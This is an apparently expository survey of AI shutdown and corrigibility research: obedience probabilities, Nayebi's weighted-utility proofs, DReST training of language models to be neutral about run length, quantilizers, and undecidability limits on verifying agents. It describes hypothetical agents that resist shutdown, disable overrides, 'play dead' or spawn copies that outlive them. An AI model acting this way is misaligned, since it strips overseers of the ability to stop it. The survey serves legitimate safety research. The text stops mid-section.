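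Obedience and vigilance must hold with certainty, but caution only has to hold on average. Suppose an agent that runs a power grid has already done 2 units of good by the time anyone might stop it, but on one day in a thousand a sudden halt would cause a net loss of 1,000. The expected utility of shutdown is about +1, so the agent counts as cautious even though shutting it down on the wrong day would cause the large loss. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects how much the human dislikes risk, so a very risk-averse overseer would have to assign that day a loss far greater than 1,000.

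Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form of obedience, in which the agent never ignores a request that the human actually makes. An agent that ignores all requests at night satisfies this weaker form if its overseer never makes requests at night, but it fails the full one because do(H = 0) includes requests at times when the overseer would not normally make them. Their results guarantee only the weaker form for utility indifference and the full form for causal indifference.

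### When the overseer changes their mind

An agent can also do what the human wants without being under their control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It shuts down whenever it should because it has worked out what the user really wants, but its probability of obeying is 0. If the user later decides that being obeyed matters most, the chatbot's behavior is worth −1 to them, whereas shutting it down would be worth 0.

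Alexander Turner proposed non-obstruction in 2020 as a test for this problem. An agent is non-obstructive if, after specified changes in the human's values and behavior, the human is still better off with it than if it shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance.

Their definition of such changes relies on a coupling. For each setting of the noise terms in which the human was vigilant before the change, the human must also be vigilant after it. The overall probabilities of vigilance before and after the change are not enough to check this. The obedience condition needs no coupling because it refers to a single probability.

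### From 100% to 99%

To see why Carey and Everitt insist on a probability of exactly 1, suppose an agent is worth +1 in 90% of cases and −L in the other 10%. Its overseer orders a stop in exactly the harmful cases, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent ignores each order with probability ε, its expected value is

0.9 − 0.1εL.

For agent C, ε is 0.01, so the expected value becomes negative when L exceeds 900. The table shows how quickly the requirement tightens.

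| Loss in a harmful case | Break-even rate of ignored orders |
|---|---|
| 90 | 10% |
| 900 | 1% |
| 9,000 | 0.1% |
| 9,000,000 | 0.0001% |

No single value of ε suits all stakes. Carey and Everitt prove more generally that, for any agent with an obedience probability below 1, a vigilant human could have values and behavior that make the agent harmful. They construct such a case by attaching a large enough penalty to ignored orders.

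An operator therefore needs perfect obedience only when the possible loss has no limit. If a purchasing agent has a spending limit that keeps L below 900, for example, agent C's 99% may be good enough.

The average rate can also mislead. Suppose a different agent ignores orders in 10% of the harmful cases but always obeys in the harmless ones. A tester who gives orders at random times will find an obedience probability of 0.99, because only 10% of cases are harmful. But the overseer in the example gives orders only in the harmful cases, where the obedience probability is 0.9, so the break-even loss is 90 instead of 900. An obedience probability of exactly 1 rules out this weakness, at least in situations that have some chance of occurring.

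If there is time to give agent C a second order, the break-even loss rises from 900 to 90,000, because C very rarely ignores two orders in a row.

The overseer's attention may be a bigger problem than the agent's obedience. If the overseer misses 10% of the harmful cases, a perfectly obedient agent breaks even at a loss of 90, and agent C breaks even at about 83. Improving the overseer's attention would make much more difference than raising C's obedience from 99% to 100%, but a specification that covers only the agent's response to orders doesn't address the overseer's attention.

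### Accepting a small chance of failure

Language models that sample their output can't easily meet a requirement to shut down with probability exactly 1. Gunter and colleagues note that, if we ignore rounding, sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so they count a policy as safe even if it has a small probability of failing to shut down.

A model may become less likely to shut down when its inputs change between testing and use. One analysis represents each input as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and assumes that the model's output can't change too abruptly from one point to the next. Under that assumption, it proves a limit on how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs move away from those in the tests.

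The paper also considers agents that score close to the maximum on a known reward function. If all such agents shut down within N steps on average in one environment, then in any sufficiently similar environment, agents that score slightly closer to the maximum shut down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. This does not hold when an agent can "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost like shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment could create such a state, and the agent might then never shut down.

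Gunter and colleagues' definition is weaker than obedience, as they acknowledge. It requires the agent to shut down at some point, but not necessarily when the overseer asks. An agent could ignore an order, finish its work and then turn itself off, and still meet the definition.

Engineers can avoid depending on the language model's choice of token by adding an external override, such as a timer that cuts the power. Carey and Everitt's formal model allows for this, since the human's request can shut the agent down directly and bypass its later decision, D₂. The agent could still use its earlier decisions to disable the override or start helpers elsewhere.

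### Five goals in order of priority

Utility indifference balances the agent's incentives exactly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead makes deference outweigh everything else. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five components, and the weights must be far enough apart that lower priorities can't outweigh higher ones. The weights in this table satisfy the paper's conditions in a simple case where the task is worth between −1 and 1.

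| Component | How it is scored | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting or turning itself off without it | 7 |
| Access to the switch | A penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all of the agent's messages are true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changing how well other goals could be achieved | 3 |
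| Usefulness | The value of the task to the human | 1 |

Nayebi proves that every optimal agent in a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game waits, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. An agent that acts without waiting loses 14 points for deference and can gain at most 13 in return (8 for truthfulness, 3 for low impact and 2 for usefulness), so waiting is always better.

This holds however information is divided between the human and the assistant. In the file-deletion game, Nayebi's assistant would wait even with legacy code. If it couldn't send messages, keeping the human in charge by waiting would reduce the average payoff from 7/4 to 1. The result also holds for humans who sometimes choose wrongly, because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on how good the human's decisions are.

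Once the assistant waits, a decision to turn it off always succeeds under the rules of the game. The probability of obedience is therefore exactly 1, and the game does not include the possibility of a faulty switch.

### What learning errors do to the guarantee

A trained agent will have imperfect estimates of its five scores and won't always find the best plan. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure, meaning that the agent acts without waiting, lies or has an avoidable impact, is at most

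C(ε_plan + 4ε_model).

Here ε_plan is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best possible score, and ε_model is the largest error in its estimate of the total score. C depends on the margins set by the weights. In the example, deference wins 14 to 13, a margin of 1. The margins for truthfulness and low impact are 3 and 1, so C = 1/1 + 1/3 + 1/1 = 7/3.

If both errors are 0.01, the bound on the failure probability is about 12%. To guarantee a failure probability below 1%, both errors would have to be below about 0.0009, while total scores range over roughly 30 points. Multiplying all the weights by ten would increase the margins, but it wouldn't help if the errors grew by the same factor.

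Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible situation. A model that is off by 5 points in one situation out of 10,000, and perfect in the rest, has a mean-squared error of only 0.0025. But its largest error is 5, which puts the bound on its failure probability far above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Training normally reduces average error, so it can leave large errors in rare situations, where a stop order might matter most.

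The single-round theorem also assumes that no outcome is worse than −B, which limits the harm from failures. In the earlier example, where the maximum loss is 900, the theorem guarantees a positive expected value if failures occur less than about 0.1% of the time. The direct calculation allowed 1%. Nayebi's condition is stricter because it treats every failure as causing the maximum loss, whereas the agent in the example is harmful only 10% of the time.

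### More than one round

The guarantee becomes much weaker when the agent makes a series of decisions. The agent adds up its scores over time, with each round counting for a fraction γ as much as the one before. It might defer less now to score higher later, so the margins have to outweigh anything it could gain in later rounds.

According to Nayebi's appendix, suitable weights exist if γ is less than 1/3 in the most favourable case. But γ must be below 1/9 for two reasons alone. The low-impact margin can't be larger than the fourth weight, and the possible gain from later rounds grows with the sum of all the weights, of which the first three must each be larger than the fourth. An agent with such a low γ almost ignores rewards beyond the next round or two. For higher values, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but doesn't show how to do this without also shrinking the margins, which come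 from the same rewards.

The bound on the failure probability also grows with the number of rounds. Later failures lower the agent's overall performance less, so an agent that is close to optimal overall could still fail often towards the end. If γ is 0.05 and the bound for the first round is one in a million, the bound for five rounds is 17%. For six rounds it is above 1, so the theorem no longer rules out any failure rate, though the true rate may be much lower.

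Nayebi's multi-round theorem guarantees a benefit to the human only if the expected usefulness in the worst safe situation is at least B, the upper bound on usefulness. The expected usefulness must therefore equal B, and the formula then allows no error. As a result, the theorem doesn't guarantee a benefit from any agent with learning or planning errors, though the single-round version can.

### Corrigible and still harmful

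Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. In one example, the task is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and an inattentive overseer approves everything. A perfectly corrigible agent waits for approval, gets it and causes a loss of 2. In another, the task is always slightly useful, so an agent that disables its off switch and carries out the task is beneficial but not corrigible.

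This is consistent with Carey and Everitt's proof, because the first example has neither a vigilant human nor a cautious agent. Nayebi restores the guarantee by assuming both conditions and applying Carey and Everitt's result. But Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the human is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes that the human already is, which is a strong assumption about someone who has to approve every action.

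Nayebi criticises Carey and Everitt's framework for requiring access to the human's utility function. Carey and Everitt had raised much the same problem themselves. Their proposed algorithm imposes their three conditions as constraints, but two of these, vigilance and caution, depend on what the human really values. Engineers who knew that could simply build an agent to maximise it. Nayebi's deference score avoids this problem because checking whether an agent waited doesn't require knowing what anyone values, but the guarantee of benefit still relies on vigilance and caution.

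### The claim to a complete solution

In 2025, Nayebi described the work as the first implementable framework for corrigibility. In the workshop version, published in February 2026, Nayebi calls it "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", which limits the claim to that game. Nayebi also says there that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and presents the five components as a guide to what developers should try to measure.

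The earlier version was more specific about how to do that. It suggested scoring deference by the probability of a stop token and truthfulness by factual-accuracy tests. These are reasonable measures, but a model that samples its tokens would still have some chance of not stopping, so the exact theorem wouldn't apply to it.

Nayebi argues that the five separate components avoid an impossibility result proved in the same paper. Under that result, no agent that maximises a single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' formal requirements in every environment that includes an action permanently replacing all later rewards with a higher constant. The agent always does best by taking that action. But Nayebi's agent also maximises a single number, the weighted sum of its components, so it would have the same incentive if it could replace that sum with a high enough constant.

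The proposal deals with this by penalising changes to the agent's values and by building those values in so that the agent can't change them. The second safeguard matters more, because a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty. Nayebi also requires every agent the system creates to inherit the same values, and proves that no general method can check an arbitrary agent after someone has tampered with it. The solution is therefore complete only for an agent whose values neither it nor anyone else can overwrite.

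## Random choice as a safety property

Chance weakens many of the guarantees in formal specifications of shutdown, but some researchers want to use it to keep agents under control. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, proposes training agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, so that they won't resist being shut down. Jessica Taylor proposed agents that pick at random from a set of fairly good actions, because the best action might be extreme.

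### Why an agent might prevent its own shutdown

Thornley's programme starts from a theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, in which case someone will press it with probability g. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or press the button itself, which raises it to h. According to the theorem, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it has the opposite preference.

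Utility indifference aims to remove such incentives from agents that maximise points. Thornley's theorem covers other agents too, because it makes only these six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
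- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Thorstad mainly questions what the last assumption implies once a human has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running but care about respecting requests, or treat a request as evidence that continuing would do harm. Thornley's theorem doesn't include requests, so it doesn't show that such an agent would resist one. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to tampering with the button, and wants instead to remove the preference for running longer.

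### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A trajectory is a complete run of an agent, ending in shutdown. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires the agent to prefer some trajectories to others of the same length but to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. The same-length preferences give the agent a reason to do its work well.

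*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y. It lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random, even if it picks one more often than the other.

An agent can lack a preference between a short run and a long run without valuing them equally. Suppose it can choose a short run with a coin worth 1, a long run with a coin worth 1, or a long run with a coin worth 2. It prefers the long run with the better coin to the other long run, but has no preference between the short run and either of them. If it valued the short run exactly as much as each long run, it would have to value the two long runs equally too. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor values them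 equally. Thornley and colleagues intend this incompleteness to avoid the theorems that predict interference with shutdown, because those theorems assume complete preferences.

### From a coin flip to leaving the button alone

An agent that flips a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley and colleagues reply that a deployed agent always chooses between gambles over how long it will run, never between definite run lengths. Resisting might leave a 1% chance of early shutdown and cooperating a 99% chance, but both run lengths remain possible in both cases. A competent agent should never treat a run length as impossible, because no later evidence could then change its mind.

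To explain how such an agent would choose between gambles, they describe an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to decide which flavour a customer gets. A customer who has no preference between the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between run lengths shouldn't give up resources to make one of them more likely. Resisting shutdown almost always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its task, so the agent shouldn't resist.

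POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will be unwilling to give anything up to shift the odds. Thornley and colleagues argue that training would tend to produce this unwillingness, because an agent that makes such a sacrifice could have shifted the odds without one in situations where it had chosen at random. They describe their argument as plausible but somewhat speculative.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger condition called Neutrality+. The agent adds up its expected scores for each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. This table gives an invented example.

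| Option | Chance of a long run | Score if short | Score if long | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 20% | 10 | 50 | 18 | 60 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 80% | 9 | 48 | 40.2 | 57 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will delay shutdown, whereas a Neutrality+ agent will not try to change when shutdown happens, as if it were certain that it couldn't.

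### The DReST reward

Thornley and colleagues train agents to satisfy POST with a reward function they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). It works as follows:

1. The agent plays a series of short episodes in identical surroundings, without being able to tell which episode it is in.
2. In each episode, it chooses a run length and collects coins. The trainer divides the coins' value by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so a perfect short run scores the same as a perfect long one.
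3. The trainer multiplies this score by a factor that is lower the more often the agent has already chosen that length.

In episode i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier episodes in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at that length. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent that always collects everything it can might earn the following rewards.

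| Episode | Length chosen | Earlier choices of that length | Exponent of λ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Short | 0 | −1 | 1.11 |
| 4 | Long | 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Over 32 episodes, an agent that always chooses the longer run earns a total reward of 15.9, while one that chooses by flipping a fair coin averages 32.7. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each run length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

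The proof depends on the agent being unable to tell the episodes apart. If it could count them, it could choose the short run 16 times and then the long run 16 times. It would earn 36.9, more than the coin flip earns, without any randomness.

### Neutrality and usefulness

The experiments measure how random the choice of length is with Shannon entropy:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, a 50/50 split gives 1 bit, a 90/10 split gives 0.47, and a certain choice gives 0.

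Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the run length it chose. An agent that chooses a short run and collects the only coin within reach scores 1, even if it could have collected many more in a longer run.

### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST in gridworlds, which are small mazes where an agent moves one square at a time. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button. The best available coin is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for collecting coins, for 131,072 episodes each. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time and took the best coin available for either length. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button.

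Each of these agents learned a single maze by storing its choices in a table. Cullen and colleagues instead trained neural networks on 976 mazes, using two common methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new mazes. In the new mazes, the DReST agents collected a larger share of the available coins than the ordinary agents, although the ordinary agents had done better in the training mazes. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice made the DReST agents less likely to memorise the training mazes, but they haven't tested this explanation separately.

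These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Standard Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong proved safe to interrupt, can't learn a random policy, so it doesn't work with DReST. Thornley and colleagues point to a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained with a variant of Q-learning allowed interruptions, while one trained with A2C learned to resist them. DReST could therefore help where Orseau and Armstrong's result doesn't apply.

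### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues also turned the mazes into multiple-choice questions for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The model could press a button and collect a more valuable coin, leave the button alone and collect a less valuable one, or choose one of three worse options. After ordinary training, it pressed the button and collected the more valuable coin in all 1,000 test questions. After DReST training, it did so in 436 and left the button alone and collected the less valuable coin in the other 564.

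In June 2026 the group posted an expanded version, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, on the forum LessWrong. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts about 40 kinds of task, then tested them on 500 prompts about other kinds. Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 before this training to 0.487 afterwards, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502.

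| Test | Usefulness without DReST | Neutrality without DReST | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gridworld | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| New gridworlds, PPO | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New gridworlds, A2C | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

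The training clearly makes models choose randomly between run lengths, including on unfamiliar tasks. But the tasks are simple, and the language models choose from a short list of options instead of carrying out long jobs with tools.

### A missing preference or just noise

Random behaviour doesn't always show that an agent lacks a preference in the ordinary sense. Agent C ignores one stop order in a hundred, so by Thornley's definition it has no preference between stopping and carrying on, though it seems more natural to call it an obedient agent with a fault. The definition also makes a language model's preferences depend on its sampling temperature. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1 has no preference between them at that setting, but has one at temperature zero, where it always picks the more probable option.

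Thornley and colleagues ran an experiment that makes the distinction even harder to draw. They stopped adjusting the reward to account for the best possible score at each length, then kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. But an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 can choose one length 89% of the time, which could well reflect a preference for the more valuable coin. They reply that even an agent that chooses by flipping a biased coin would be foolish to give something up to bias it further.

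Whether an agent will accept a lower score to delay shutdown is therefore a better test than whether it chooses at random. In the June experiments, the models could delay shutdown by accepting a lower score at every run length, and delaying still raised the expected score, as in the invented example above. DReST training reduced Qwen's average probability of delaying shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. If DReST had only made the models noisier, these probabilities should have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Llama's moved further from 0.5 and Qwen's fell well below it.

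Further tests varied how delaying shutdown affected the models' scores. Qwen favoured a delay that improved its score at every length, was close to indifferent when the delay had no effect on its score, and weakly avoided one that made its score worse. This is roughly what the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown. That might be safer, but the training was meant to remove its preference about shutdown.

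After training, Qwen would still pay to delay shutdown in about 30% of cases when sampled at a temperature of 1. Delaying was its most likely choice on only 0.6% of prompts, down from 59%, so at temperature zero it would almost never delay.

An earlier test on Llama-3.2-3B gives weaker evidence. In this test, the model could influence a human overseer to make a longer run more likely. An ordinarily trained model did so on 91% of 100 prompts, and a DReST model did so on 47%, which is about the rate expected from a coin flip.

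### Indifference to shutdown is not obedience

None of these experiments measured how likely an agent is to obey a stop order. In the gridworlds, the agent is shut down at a set time unless it presses the button to delay the shutdown, so it doesn't have to do anything to stop.

Indifference to run length could make an agent disobey an order to shut itself down if obeying takes a little effort, such as closing several programs. The agent won't make an effort to change its run length, even to shorten it, so it should keep working. For the same reason, it wouldn't repair a broken off switch, although Soares and colleagues' criteria require it to. Trainers could reward obedience and repairs among runs of the same length, but they would then be relying on extra training that POST doesn't provide. The proposal better suits a switch that works without the agent's help, where the main danger is that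 the agent will interfere.

An indifferent agent might still interfere with shutdown when doing so takes no extra effort. If two replies to an operator take equal effort and one would delay shutdown, the agent might pick either. Thornley and colleagues think resisting shutdown takes some effort in almost all situations, but they accept there are exceptions.

An agent could also create other agents that keep running after it stops. In the discussion beneath the June version, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST doesn't guarantee an agent won't do this. The defender argues that copies of the agent would be equally indifferent to shutdown and that the agent wouldn't use resources to hide what it was doing, so humans would have a better chance of noticing and stepping in.

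### The cost to performance

Thorstad objects that these agents have a high safety tax, meaning they give up a lot of performance for safety. In one of Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent can collect 4 every time, but a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the best coin in the long run were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would average 501. It would still score 1 for usefulness, because that measure takes the length of each run as given.

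Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you'll have more money if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent that plans for each run length separately ignores its power to choose a better length.

A neutral agent can miss any number of coins, but the share it can miss is limited. If it chooses between two lengths with equal probability, it gets at least half of the best possible average. With 100 lengths, it might get little more than 1%.

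Cullen and colleagues had already accepted that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They use it because collecting the most coins in a maze like this one would require an agent to always choose the longer run, and they want to remove that preference. They argue that random choices between run lengths belong to the training environment, and that in the wider world a Neutrality+ agent should behave like a person who can't affect their chance of dying at any moment but still has reasons to work well. Trainers can also teach it to finish tasks promptly. The group plans to test how well such agents perform without taking run length as given.

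They also report that DReST requires only modest extra training. DReST agents overtook ordinary agents in the new gridworlds within 10 million steps, though the small Llama model took much longer to reach maximum usefulness with DReST than with ordinary training. This evidence concerns how quickly agents learn, so it doesn't address Thorstad's objection about what they give up once trained.

The defence explains why a deployed agent might not flip coins, but it doesn't remove the loss in performance. In the invented example, the Neutrality+ agent accepts an expected score of 18 when it could have got 40.2. If a delivery robot's training treated a flat battery as shutdown, the robot might refuse to detour to recharge. Trainers could avoid this by defining shutdown more narrowly, but some loss is unavoidable whenever a longer run would be valuable and the agent has to give something up to get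 it. Thorstad argues that developers should first establish how likely agents are to resist shutdown, because the loss may not be worth accepting.

### Choosing at random from trusted actions

Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a way to limit how far an agent departs from behaviour that people already trust. A quantilizer starts with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the actions that experienced employees take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by how useful it expects them to be and keeps the top fraction q. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the employees. As q gets smaller, it behaves more like an agent that always picks the action it expects to be most useful.

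Let P(x) be the probability of action x in the trusted distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. An action outside the best fraction has Q(x) = 0. The actions inside it had a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. For every action, therefore,

Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q.

If action x does an amount of harm h(x), which can't be negative, multiplying both sides by h(x) and adding up over all actions gives

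Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)h(x).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If the employees cause an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful actions are in the best tenth. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

The same reasoning applies to stop orders. If employees ignore one order in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ignores at most one in 100. Its obedience probability is then at least 0.99, the same as agent C's.

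An engineer can draw ten actions from the trusted distribution and take the best, which gives the same bound without ranking every possible action. The chance that a given action appears among the ten is at most ten times its probability in the trusted distribution. The protection therefore comes from staying close to trusted behaviour, and random choice is one way to do that.

### Where the bound fails

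The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution. Suppose employees take a disastrous action once in 1,000 cases, but a model trained on their records wrongly gives it a probability of 5%. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer could take that action half the time. An accurate model would limit the risk to 1%, but even that may be unacceptable if the harm is very large. The calculation also assumes that the harm of an action doesn't depend on how often the agent takes it. One large share sale may be harmless, but thousands of copies of an agent making the same sale could crash a market.

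The bound can become much weaker over a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires five particular actions in a row, and employees take each with probability 0.1. They would complete the series once in 100,000 attempts on average. If each action makes up the best tenth at its step, a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time will complete the series every time. Choosing between whole five-step plans would keep the risk to at most one in 10,000, but the agent would need a trusted distribution over complete plans.

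Quantilizers also give up some performance for safety. If employees would find a brilliant solution only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose it at most once in 100,000. A smaller q would raise that limit, but it would raise the bound on harm by the same factor.

### True chance and pseudorandom numbers

A good pseudorandom generator can work as well as true chance in both proposals, as long as the agent can't use the seed to predict the draws. During DReST training, an agent that knew the seed and its place in the sequence could tell the episodes apart, and might learn a fixed pattern like the one that earns 36.9. The agent can't do this if a separate program makes the draws and the agent never sees the seed.

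A quantilizer's bound on harm is an average over seeds. An operator who tries 100 seeds and keeps the highest-scoring action could raise a 1% risk of disaster to as much as 63%, if the disastrous action scores highest. True randomness wouldn't prevent this, since the operator could ask for 100 fresh draws. Limiting how often anyone can redraw therefore matters more than whether the numbers are truly random.

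## What can be proved or measured about obedience

Specifications describe what an agent should do, and training can make it more likely to do so, but an overseer still needs evidence that a particular agent will obey. They can try to prove this, which would cover every situation the agent could meet, or they can give it many stop orders and count how many it ignores.

### Why no program can check every agent

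Proving things about a deterministic agent can be hard, even though its code and inputs fix everything it does. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general method can tell, from a program's code and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. This is the halting problem. "Halting" here means that a calculation ends, not that a system obeys a stop order.

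Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program finishes or runs forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "finishes", and finishes at once if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about all programs.

No algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it would ever ignore a stop order. Given any program P, we can build an agent that runs P in the background, obeys every stop order until P finishes, and ignores every order after that. This agent would ignore an order only if P finishes, so an algorithm that could decide the question for every agent would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

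*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it will never find one. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. Running the program to a given step shows what it does there, but nobody yet knows whether it will ever perform the forbidden action.

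### The containment argument

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that decides whether a given program will harm people.

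Their proof uses a program that first runs an arbitrary calculation in isolation, then does something harmful if and only if the calculation finishes. A procedure that always predicted harm correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute a containment strategy for it.

The title "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" claims more than the paper proves. The proof rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one, but it leaves open a filter that blocks every harmful program along with some harmless ones. The crudest such filter blocks everything. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this as complete isolation and dislike it because it gives up the machine's benefits, but that drawback doesn't make containment impossible.

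They also accept that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none is a troublesome case. They doubt this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

### Agents with tools, and agents that use chance

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that the halting problem applies to a language model when software connects it to a computer that can run any program, even though the model itself does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. Their example is an agent that uses the computer to run one program and, if that program finishes, requests a dangerous one. The agent's rule is trivial, but whether it ever makes the dangerous request depends on whether the first program finishes.

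Time limits on tools prevent this problem. Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable if the tools have time limits, the agent's memory has a fixed size, and there is a workable test for which programs are dangerous. But deciding can still take far too long. In general, it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. They also report that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each is provably safe alone.

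Randomness in an agent's behavior doesn't change what anyone can compute about the agent. Franco and Gershenson treat a stochastic agent as a deterministic one with random bits as an extra input. Pérez-Acle similarly considers every program that an agent has some chance of writing, each of which is deterministic.

Almost any model that samples its tokens at random could disobey at some point, unless something outside the model prevents it. The overseer therefore learns more by asking how often the model will disobey, and answering that question usually requires measurement.

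### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi proves that no program can correctly determine, for every pair of agent and environment, whether there is any chance that the agent will ever violate corrigibility in that environment. For any program P, Nayebi can construct a pair in which a violation occurs if and only if P halts, so a program that could always detect violations would also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. Current methods of using AI systems to oversee other AI systems don't remove this limit.

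This matters most for agents that someone has tampered with, because their designers can no longer rely on what they built. Nayebi lists three options: allow only a restricted class of agents, accept statistical guarantees, or depend on incentives, detection and response instead of complete verification.

Checking for violations is easier if the check covers only the first H steps. If the agent and its environment are both deterministic, running them together for H steps shows whether a violation occurs. For stochastic pairs, Nayebi claims that a fast randomised procedure can decide whether the probability of a violation in that time is exactly zero.

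There is probably no fast procedure that can tell, for every randomised agent, whether its probability of disobedience is exactly zero. For example, an agent could fill in a large logic puzzle at random and ignore the next order only if it has solved the puzzle. Its probability of disobedience is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so the procedure would also quickly identify every unsolvable logic puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Repeated runs can show that violations are rarer than some chosen rate, but they can't distinguish a very small probability from zero.

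The check also needs a complete description of the environment. An overseer may have one for a gridworld, but not for an agent that reads email and browses the web.

### Why a stop order needs a deadline

Undecidability can make good behaviour harder to confirm than bad behaviour. Pérez-Acle notes that watching a program for long enough will catch any forbidden action it takes, but that no amount of watching can prove it will never take one. If a program must eventually answer every request, there is no general way to confirm either that it will or that it won't, because an unanswered request may need more time and answering one request doesn't guarantee an answer to the next.

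The table applies this reasoning to stop orders given to deterministic agents.

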